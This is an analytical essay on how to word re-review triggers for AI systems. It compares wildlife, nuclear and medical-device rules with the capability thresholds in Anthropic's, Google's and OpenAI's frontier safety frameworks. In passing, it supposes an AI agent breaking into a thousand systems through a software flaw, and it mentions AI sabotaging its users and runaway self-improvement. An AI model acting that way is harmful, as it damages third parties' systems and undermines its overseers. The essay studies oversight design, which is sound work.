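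The result is a two-tier design in which a precise trigger ends permission and a broad one only reopens the review. The tortoise decision similarly distinguished exceeding a limit on take from learning something new about a project. Schultz and Nie compare triggers to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal standard that nobody may cross, while a yellow light shows that a protected resource is being harmed and that the agency should slow down or do more to protect it.

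Federal land managers have used two tiers of triggers for the sage-grouse. Under the Bureau of Land Management's *Process for Evaluating Greater Sage-Grouse Land Use Plan Adaptive Management* (2017), a memo that expired in 2021, each state office checked its population and habitat data at least once a year. A "hard" trigger led to responses already set out in the land-use plan. The office could impose stricter conservation measures on individual projects after a "soft" trigger.

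Another strength of the memo was that officials could act before they knew the cause. In the squirrel case, they had to agree on what had emptied the middens before doing anything. After a hard trigger for the sage-grouse, they carried out the plan's responses and investigated the cause separately. An AI company could likewise block the agent's logins first, then find out whether the agent, a customer or a faulty update was responsible. The memo's weaknesses were that it set no deadline for the investigation and told offices to cover the extra work from their existing budgets.

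The case for different tiers draws on an old legal argument about rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, gets much of its content afterwards, when someone judges what a driver did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between them by comparing the cost of working out the details in advance with the cost of doing so later.

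That comparison favours a rule for logins, because the agent logs in all day and the drafters need to settle the question only once. It favours a standard for unusual kinds of break-in, because drafters could spend months writing rules for attacks that never happen. Rules also cover both too much and too little. The login trigger would apply if the agent harmlessly used a guest password that a supplier had put on its website for everyone, but not if the agent broke in through a software flaw.

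Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same argument to the regulation of advanced AI. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and becoming more specific over time, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators don't yet have the expertise to write good rules. Two tiers make this possible: whenever the broad trigger uncovers a new kind of break-in, the drafters can write a precise trigger for it.

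Their recommendation, however, depends on regulators and other outsiders closely overseeing how developers comply. Without that oversight, the company decides what a broad trigger means. A large developer may also shape the standard by example, if reviewers judge what is reasonable by what leading companies do. A trigger also has to identify when a developer's work has fallen short, and a principle such as "AI systems should be safe" can guide the work without doing that.

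A more serious objection to the two-tier design is that the worst surprise may get the weakest response. If the agent found a software flaw and entered a thousand systems, it would not set off the precise trigger, and the company could keep it running while the auditor spent a week considering the evidence. The drafters could let the auditor suspend the agent for up to seven days during that time. The company would lose some of the certainty that the two tiers promise, but this is probably worth it, because the company can make up for a lost week and the owners of the thousand systems may not be able to undo the damage.

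Like a safe harbour, the precise tier can also give the company a reason not to look. If one recorded login can shut down its main product, the company benefits from a gateway that records fewer logins. That is a good reason to give an outsider direct access to the records and responsibility for testing the gateway.

Broad triggers have a different weakness, because officials can easily decline to act on them, as they did in the Arizona grazing dispute. A dominant theme in the six cases Schultz and Nie studied was how little anyone could do to enforce the monitoring or the promised responses. A duty to answer by a fixed date, with published reasons, stops the company from leaving a trigger unanswered, though it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

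On balance, two tiers of triggers are better than one. An approval with only precise triggers would not cover surprises. But if every trigger could end permission, either the drafters would be under pressure to make them all narrow, or the company would face a shutdown whenever someone reported a plausible concern.

### Where the comparison with wildlife law breaks down

A limit on take works partly because of the laws and institutions around it, which AI often lacks. The most important is a general ban like the one on take, which makes a safe harbour worth keeping. Most AI companies need no safe harbour, because no general law bans them from releasing a capable model. The drafters of an AI trigger therefore have to create the consequence of crossing it themselves, through a contract, a licence or a published policy that the law obliges the company to follow.

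Governments can also lift a background ban. According to Environmental Science Associates' *Recent Developments Under FESA Section 7* (2026), a federal committee exempted oil and gas activities under the Gulf's offshore leasing programme from consultation and from the ban on take on 31 March 2026. This was the first time in the Act's 52 years that the national security provision had been used to exempt a whole programme. The limits for those activities may have been as clear as before, but exceeding them no longer had the same legal effect.

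AI also has few equivalents of the wildlife agencies. Anyone can judge whether a trigger is clearly worded, but nobody outside the company can tell whether an agent has exceeded it without access to the records. The auditor in the invented example has that access only because the company agreed to it. OpenAI reported the July break-in to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that a US agency would need its authority from Congress, and that an approval system could raise questions about companies' right to fair procedures.

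The wildlife agencies learned to explain their surrogates because judges struck down limits that came without an explanation, but an AI company that gives no reason for avoiding a number will often face only criticism. The justification test is therefore the easiest to ignore, although customers, insurers and boards can still ask for the explanation.

Court review also has drawbacks. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that because US agencies expect litigation, they put everything they can think of into a single decision, defend it in court and "never look back". They propose a separate procedure for suitable decisions, with planned pauses for review. A company that can revise its own approval without having to defend it in court can reopen it more easily, if it wants to.

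The lack of a countable unit of harm is mainly a problem for triggers based on what a model could help someone do. A wildlife agency can sometimes check a surrogate by counting animals, as biologists do when they compare the number of active middens with the number of squirrels. Investigators can occasionally do something similar with break-ins, by tracing one and seeing whether the gateway recorded it. Nobody can run that kind of check on a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. The causation test still applies there, but the drafters must rely on experiments and expert argument, and should be less confident that the surrogate tracks the danger.

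For that reason, the analogy suits an AI system used for a known purpose better than a general-purpose model. Wildlife law makes a similar distinction. The eCFR requires no incidental take statement for a programme that only sets the framework for later projects, and the wildlife agencies address take when they are consulted on each project. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service explained in 2015 that such programmes generally lack details of where, when and how they will affect a species. A developer releasing a model for any purpose lacks the same details about its future users. By contrast, a company that sells a purchasing agent knows which tools the agent has and what it is supposed to do, so it can choose a surrogate as specific as a login.

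The clarity, causation and timing tests depend least on wildlife law's institutions, because anyone can apply them to the wording of a trigger and the assessment behind it. The monitoring test still works without them if an outsider can inspect the records. The consequences test depends most on what the drafters can add.

Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. A trigger that fires after the release can lead to warnings and better defences, but none of these substitutes can withdraw the model. When a law lets an agency carry out a project in stages, the wildlife rules in the eCFR allow the agency to proceed with one stage before the review of the whole is complete, but only if that stage doesn't violate the Act's provision on irreversible commitments of resources. Releasing weights is an irreversible commitment, so any trigger meant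 to stop it has to fire during testing or while the developer still offers the model only through its own servers.

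## How do AI developers word capability limits without numbers?

AI developers usually word a capability limit as a description of someone doing harm with a model's help. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background, but gives no figure for "significantly".

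That wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company said in August 2026 that it would rewrite that framework.

### Who gets help, and compared with what?

A threat scenario of this kind has to settle who the model is helping, what they could do without it, and how much help is too much. The developers settle some of these points and leave others open:

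| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | How much is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | "Significantly" helps with a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need |
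| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | Anyone with a basic relevant background | The tools of 2021 | Gives "meaningful" help |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, cyberattacks | Not stated | No generative AI | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

A fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, stops the limit from moving as tools improve. If assessors instead compared each model with the other tools available at the time, a model could help a beginner far more than anything from 2023 did and still pass because a rival had already released something similar.

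Google uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When judging that risk, its staff may take into account that another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because withholding one model protects nobody from an equally capable one, but several developers could each use the others as an excuse. Anthropic allows the same argument under a stricter procedure. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

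Anthropic's threshold for new weapons now compares the model with an expert. In 2025, the threshold was whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. In the May 2026 version, it is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. The newer threshold is easier to judge, because assessors can give the model and a few specialists the same difficult problems and compare the answers. They still can't observe whether a team could build a weapon with the model's help, because nobody may let a team try.

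### Anthropic's biology threshold against the six tests

The threshold for known weapons does well on causation because it describes the harmful act itself. Anthropic's staff use surrogates only when they choose tests to judge whether a model fits that description. The policy leaves that choice open because Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide. This is more honest than inventing a percentage, but Anthropic gives the same reason for every threshold, whereas a wildlife agency would have to explain why it couldn't count the particular animal. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, had already complained that companies gave little explanation of how they arrived at their thresholds.

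The wording is unclear. Even if Hong and colleagues' uplift estimate of 1.42 were exact, two careful readers could disagree about whether it counts as significant help. They might also disagree about the baseline, because Anthropic states none for this threshold.

A developer can test for the ability before release, which is early enough. But Anthropic already applies the safeguards it attaches to this threshold, including automatic filters on what the model will discuss. If one model helped one beginner in twenty complete the work and its successor helped half of them, the successor would cross no new threshold in biology until it could replace a leading specialist. This resembles the limit of "all spotted owls", under which more harm of the same kind could never count as too much. Anthropic partly covers the gap by promising to publish an analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly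 more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed.

The threshold meets the criteria for monitoring and consequences, at least on paper, because Anthropic promises regular risk reports and says it will keep safeguards no weaker than the current ones.

The following wording would repair the main faults:

> Before testing, outside specialists will list the steps where beginners most often fail and choose a harmless substitute for each. The model meets the threshold when most of a group of science graduates without laboratory training get past half of those steps with its help, and a similar group with only a search engine and 2023 AI models does not. The company will reopen the assessment each time a later model gets most of such a group past two more steps.

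Counting steps gives the assessors more evidence than counting finished projects, which were too rare in Hong and colleagues' trial to show much. The last sentence of the wording allows the limit to trigger another re-review. The wording would still be expensive to apply, and the specialists might leave out a step that matters.

### Comparing a model with the last one assessed

Developers update models too often to repeat a full assessment each time, so they need a way to tell which updates need one. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. For later versions, its staff compare general test scores and features such as model size with those of the last fully assessed version. They repeat the full assessment if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if they believe the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting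 the model's risks.

Comparing a model with the last assessed version, rather than the previous version, catches improvements that build up over several small updates. Suppose Google counted a 25% improvement as material and each update improved the model by 10%. If its staff compared each version with the one before, they would only ever see a 10% improvement and would never reassess. Compared with the last assessed version, the model would be 21% better after two updates and 33% better after three, so the third update would trigger a new assessment.

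The second condition, that an improvement undermines the reasons for the approval, is sensible but weak. It relies on what Google's staff "believe", and their answer depends on whether anyone wrote those reasons down specifically enough for evidence to contradict them. An outsider could check the next version against "We accept this risk because the model cannot plan an attack of more than three steps", but not against "We accept this risk because capabilities remain limited". Google could fix this by listing assumptions of the first kind in each assessment and treating the failure of any one of them as enough to meet the condition.

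### How do early-warning evaluations work?

An early-warning evaluation should raise an alert while a model is still short of the threshold. At Google, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and define the minimum abilities it would need. Google calls this a critical capability level.
2. They test the model on the threats in those scenarios, with the software tools and computing time that real users are likely to have.
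3. They set an alert threshold, which can draw on test results and expert opinion. It should be low enough that a model can't go from below the alert to the critical level before the next full assessment.
4. If a model reaches the alert, they assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually means safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still distant and the risks are acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

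The gap between the alert and the threshold has to be wider than the progress a developer can make between tests. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) and required an assessment after every fourfold increase. These figures would make the gap wide enough, because a model that only just passed would be due for another test at four times its effective compute, before the sixfold increase at which danger might begin.

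Anthropic could not establish the buffer in practice. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish one, and that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Some evaluations had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic dropped the figure and began to require an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It also dropped its prespecified tests, because they might miss new risks or raise an alert long before any danger.

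Google has kept the alert thresholds but doesn't give their levels in the framework. The thresholds therefore fail the test on clarity, because an outsider can't tell whether a model has reached one. Raising a threshold after a model has reached it can be justified. An alert based on exam questions may go off for every new model even if none is dangerous, and staff will stop taking it seriously. But the people who raise the threshold may have a product waiting for release. Google could give the alert levels to an outside auditor before testing, and raise one only after the auditor had seen the evidence that the model was still far from the capability limit.

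Alerts also give less warning when progress speeds up. An alert set to give six months' notice gives three if models start improving twice as fast. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

Developers can also get a warning by writing a lower threshold with milder consequences, as Google did when it added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1. In biology and related fields, this lower level covers attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". Models that reach it need an assessment of the risk left after safeguards, but not the safety case that Google requires at the critical level. This is close to the two-tier design, although both tiers rely on descriptions that Google interprets itself. Google has no lower level for cyberattacks.

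### Cyberattacks

A model meets Google's threshold for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition is nearly circular, because uplift is sufficient if it leads to severe harm, and it doesn't otherwise specify how much uplift that takes.

The phrase "expected harm" also makes this a limit on risk rather than on what the model can do. To estimate expected harm, assessors would need a value for every factor in Murray and colleagues' formula, including the number of attackers. They could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree widely about the expected harm.

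Of the six tests, the threshold most easily passes causation, because it is about the harm itself. Google justifies leaving out a figure only in general terms, saying that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and involves "some level of subjective analysis". The threshold does worst on clarity, because an outsider with all of Google's test results still couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it. This also makes it weaker on timing and monitoring, since nobody can show that a review is late. The consequences of crossing it are more definite. Google requires a safety case and a review of the remaining risk before outside release, and it recommends a level of security for the model's weights.

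OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold by what a model can do. A model reaches it if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. People can argue about which systems count as "well-defended" and how many are "many", but an evaluator could draw up a list of systems in advance. Expected harm would be a better guide to damage than ability, if anyone could estimate it, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair their flaws first.

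Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The argument over Fable 5 in June 2026 was about finding and exploiting software flaws, yet the version of the policy that Anthropic issued in July still didn't include a cyber threshold. Anthropic assesses cyber risks in other ways, and says it wants the policy to concentrate on the most catastrophic risks. But if a model's cyber skills improve after release, the policy has no threshold that applies to the improvement.

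A repaired cyber threshold could read:

> Before each release and after each major update, an outside team will run the model, with the best tools available to customers, against private copies of ten widely used and fully updated systems. The model meets the threshold if it takes control of any two of them without human help through a previously unreported flaw.

This gives outsiders something to check, and the test could detect the ability before an attacker uses it. The test could miss real danger if the ten systems were badly chosen, or exaggerate the danger because a private copy has no security staff watching it.

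### When does AI speed up AI research too much?

The thresholds for AI research contain actual multiples. Anthropic treats its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also treats it as met by a "dramatic acceleration", which requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models;
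- automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled when that gain takes only one year.

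A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example figures, five years' progress in one year would be a gain of about 59,000-fold, so OpenAI's figure describes a far more extreme change than Anthropic's. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model meets if it is as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

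Anthropic still used the doubling in November 2026. OpenAI's multiple of five dates from the 2025 text, so the promised rewrite could replace it.

These multiples are surrogates, not numeric limits on harm. Anthropic explains the causal link by saying that if AI research accelerates enough, dangerous abilities in every other field could arrive very quickly. As with the squirrel middens, someone must decide what caused a change in the surrogate. Anthropic handles this better than the Fish and Wildlife Service did, because it only has to find that automation is a plausible cause. An official who preferred to blame extra computing power would have to argue that automation could not plausibly have played a large part.

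### What counts as a doubling?

Anthropic has twice clarified what it means by the doubling. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that people could read this as doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and said it meant the rate of progress.

The two readings can give very different answers. METR, which investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, asked employees how much more productive AI made them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model estimated about 12 times on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Test scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Informal polls are weak evidence, and people may badly overestimate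 their own productivity. But on the productivity reading, the staff's estimates would have put Anthropic past the threshold while it was still using Mythos 5.

In July, Anthropic considered a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, perhaps because chips were scarce, but AI brought it back up to the usual rate. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the results would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant rate gives less reason to expect that. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

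Anthropic's reason for narrowing the threshold is defensible, but the case it excludes is still worrying. In that case, AI would be responsible for half the progress, and the full acceleration could arrive at once when the chip shortage ended. Anthropic also narrowed the threshold when its models were already close to it, and a company in that position has an incentive to make the line harder to reach. But Anthropic still declared the threshold met under the new wording four months later.

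Even with the meaning settled, companies could disagree about whether the threshold has been met. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It compares the period since October 2025 with the one before, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. The threshold is not met if the whole interval must be above two, but it is met if the interval only has to include two. Anthropic doesn't specify which rule it uses.

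The result also depends on which models the evaluators count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders without access to unreleased models therefore can't apply the threshold.

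The baseline must also come from a period without significant help from AI. Suppose that a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, then rose by 15 in 2025. Doubling the baseline would mean 30 points a year if 2025 counts as unassisted, but perhaps only 20 if it doesn't. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but also thought that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. The decision about when AI help became "significant" could therefore determine whether the threshold has been met.

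### Does a sustained speed-up come too late as a warning?

A measured speed-up is a lagging indicator, which shows a change only after it has happened. Researchers have to train and test models to measure it, and by then the faster research that produced those models is over. If progress doubles and the company needs a year of scores to be sure, it will have made two years' progress at the old rate before it acts. OpenAI's version has a longer lag relative to the danger. If "several months" means three, the company will have made 15 months' progress at the 2024 rate before the speed-up counts. OpenAI calls this its lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, but that is hardly an early sign either.

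One of Google's thresholds has the same problem. It covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so no model can meet it until the acceleration is under way. Google's other threshold, a model that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, can in principle apply earlier, but a model that can nearly do this may already have been speeding up the teams for months.

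Anthropic has conceded much of the criticism. Zinner reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus first warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, nearly four months before Anthropic declared it met. METR agreed, however, that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

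The best reply to the criticism is that Anthropic's policy uses the word "expect", which lets the company act on a forecast instead of waiting for the scores. Its declaration in November rested on what it expected from future models. Using forecasts solves the timing problem but makes the limit less clear, because an evaluator can check measured scores, whereas a forecast depends on assumptions that only the company may know. Zinner notes that the filing didn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected or when.

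Access for outside evaluators solves only part of this problem. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. This surrogate is harder to publish than a count of dead fish, because a full explanation of how AI accelerates research may help others accelerate theirs.

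The secrecy argument applies to the causes, though, and much less to the verdict. A repaired threshold could keep the evidence private and make the decision checkable:

> Every three months, the company will give an outside reviewer its measured rate of progress, including unreleased models, and a dated forecast for the next six months. The threshold is met when the central estimate of either the measured rate or the forecast rate reaches twice the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The reviewer will publish whether the threshold has been met within 14 days, and later publish how accurate the forecast was.

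This fixes the baseline and settles how to treat an uncertain estimate. It also makes a convenient forecast riskier, because the reviewer will compare it with what happened. The drawback is more false alarms, since a central estimate can reach two by chance. That seems acceptable if the immediate consequence is a review, though a company might reasonably want stronger evidence before halting its research altogether.

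Anthropic's threshold already has one firm consequence of that kind. If a risk report covers models past this threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine the unredacted version. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with milder safeguards might be sensible. The case for them is getting stronger, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

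### What do the grades for safety frameworks measure?

The wording of these frameworks now matters outside the companies that wrote them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Outside groups have also begun to grade the frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study of twelve companies, found that they generally stated no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate and no capability level at which they would pause development. The study scored the companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored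 52%.

In the AI Safety Index, from the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. The index covers six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. No company received an overall grade above C+ in the December 2025 edition. Readers can learn little about a company's thresholds from its overall grade, because the company can raise that grade by doing better in other areas.

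Both sets of grades are older than the current versions of the frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026, and Google added its lower capability levels in April. A more lasting limitation is that graders can't tell from a framework's text whether its triggers work. For example, they can give Google credit for having alert thresholds but can't tell whether those thresholds are low enough to give a warning. Graders who give credit for figures may also give it for the wrong ones, such as xAI's limit on lying.

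In early 2024, Anthropic's policy included a sixfold safety buffer, but the company had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin. A grader reading the policy then would probably have marked it highly for its precision, because outsiders learned about the problem only when Anthropic published its own review.

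## Can a change, an incident or the passing of time trigger re-review instead?

Yes, all three can trigger re-review without anyone having to measure what the system can do, which is the hardest part of the work. A developer knows when it has changed a model, a serious incident usually leaves evidence, and the passing of time is easy to track. But none of these triggers shows by itself that the danger has grown. Most updates are harmless, and a model can become more dangerous without being changed if a user finds a better way to prompt it.

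### Four legal tests for a change

Regulators in other fields have long had to distinguish the changes that need a new review from the many that don't. The EU's AI Act now makes a similar distinction for AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

| Field | What requires a new review | Compared with | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A change that causes "more than a minimal increase" in certain risks, or makes a new type of accident possible | The plant's current safety analysis | The plant's operator |
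| US medical devices | A change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The device as the regulator last cleared it | The manufacturer |
| High-risk AI in the EU | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose | The first assessment | The provider, or sometimes an outside body |
| US environmental review | New information showing significant effects that nobody has considered | The environmental impact statement | The agency responsible for the project |

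A hypothetical change shows how the first three differ. A hospital uses an AI model that reads nurses' notes and suggests the order in which emergency patients should see a doctor. A nurse confirms each suggestion. The developer wants to add a tool that lets the model search patients' old medical records. The model and its scores on every test the assessors ran stay the same.

### Nuclear plants: "more than a minimal increase"

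The nuclear rule is section 50.59 of the federal energy regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may change its plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could cause a type of accident, or a malfunction with a result, that the safety analysis did not consider. The other two cover the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the methods used to evaluate safety.

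The word "minimal" came out of a long disagreement over the rule, which dates from 1962. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07* (2000), the industry's guidance, says it became clear in 1996 that operators and the regulator had been interpreting the rule differently. In March 1998, according to the NRC, the commissioners told their staff to let operators make changes involving only "minimal increases" without approval. The NRC then endorsed the industry's guidance in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000).

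That guidance gives "minimal" a value where engineers can calculate one. A change that more than doubles the likelihood of a component malfunctioning is more than minimal. An increase in the consequences of an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the legal limit, and the dose stays within a lower guideline. For example, if the calculated dose is 50 units and the limit is 300, the gap is 250, so a change could add up to 25 units. Engineers rely on judgment for anything they can't calculate.

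The criteria for new types of accident contain no such allowance, and they would probably decide the hospital's case. If the original assessment considered only the risk that the model would misread a nurse's note, the records tool makes a different type of accident possible, because the model could open the wrong patient's file and move someone with a heart attack down the list. The developer would then need approval under the nuclear test, even if it expected this to happen once in ten years. If the original assessment had already covered mix-ups between patients, approval would depend on whether the tool made them more than minimally more likely.

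An operator might try to avoid this outcome by arguing that there is no earlier analysis to compare with. The NRC rejected that argument in its response to comments on industry guidance for digital equipment, because the absence of a safety analysis does not rule out a malfunction with a different result. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not claim that a tool adds no new risk if nobody had ever assessed the model with tools.

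The criterion on evaluation methods would also be useful for AI. An operator generally needs approval to switch to another method, unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. An operator may alter part of an existing method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". When the NRC was rewriting the rule in the 1990s, its staff insisted that engineers use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change. AI developers have no such rule, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a new harness alone can alter a score.

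The rule's main weakness is that its baseline moves because, under the text in eCFR, the safety analysis includes changes the operator has already made without approval. Suppose each of three changes makes a pump 50% more likely to fail. No single change doubles the likelihood, but after all three the pump is more than three times as likely to fail as when the NRC last looked at it. The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change, but may wait up to 24 months before sending the NRC a summary. An AI developer on the same schedule might retire a model before reporting a change to it.

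In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators rely more on numbers. Under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, they could show that an increase is minimal by calculating how the change would affect the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radiation. They would need a risk model that the NRC had already accepted for another purpose, and would still have to preserve safety margins and backup layers of protection. The six criteria that don't concern frequency or likelihood would remain, but the NRC would relax the one on methods if an operator had an approved programme for checking its models. Comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

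Nuclear regulators began with a standard written in words and are adding numbers after decades of work on risk models. AI developers have no comparable models, but they could adopt the criteria for new kinds of failure now, because those criteria require no calculation.

### Medical devices: "could significantly affect"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must file again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in its intended use.

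The agency has been trying to explain this wording for decades. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) dates the effort almost to the 1976 law that created the system. A 2011 draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over, as the National Law Review recounts. The version for software, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), concedes that the words "major" and "significant" sometimes lead the agency and manufacturers to different interpretations. It isn't binding, but it replaces the adjectives with a series of questions:

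1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the manufacturer probably doesn't need to file.
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications the FDA cleared? Again, the manufacturer probably doesn't need to file.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or modified safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably does need to file.
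4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the manufacturer again probably needs to file.

"Serious" covers death, permanent impairment and injuries that need professional medical treatment. The manufacturer answers the questions itself and keeps a record of its reasons if it decides not to file.

Three of the guidance's principles are especially relevant to AI. The first is that manufacturers should judge risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm. Software failures tend to be systematic, so the FDA says that traditional statistics can't give their probability. AI risk models have faced the same problem. Judging by severity alone is a cautious answer to it, and would bring many changes under review.

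Second, manufacturers should compare each modified device with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. Small changes therefore add up and can eventually require a new filing. This avoids the nuclear rule's moving baseline and resembles Google's practice of comparing a new model with the last one it fully assessed.

The third is that the manufacturer must file if the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, even when routine testing goes well. Test results can only count in favor of filing. If they are unexpected, the manufacturer should reconsider a decision not to file.

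One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the hospital's new tool. A manufacturer adds another calculated measure to a monitor of brain activity. The old measures could already mislead a doctor, but an error in the new calculation would be a new cause of misdiagnosis that the cleared monitor did nothing to control, so the manufacturer has to file. If the hospital's model counted as a device, opening the wrong patient's file would likewise be a new cause of a dangerous ranking. The developer could reply that the cleared version already checked patients' identity numbers for another purpose, and the guidance does count existing controls. But the tool is presumably meant to improve the rankings, and a significant effect on clinical performance, good or bad, requires a filing.

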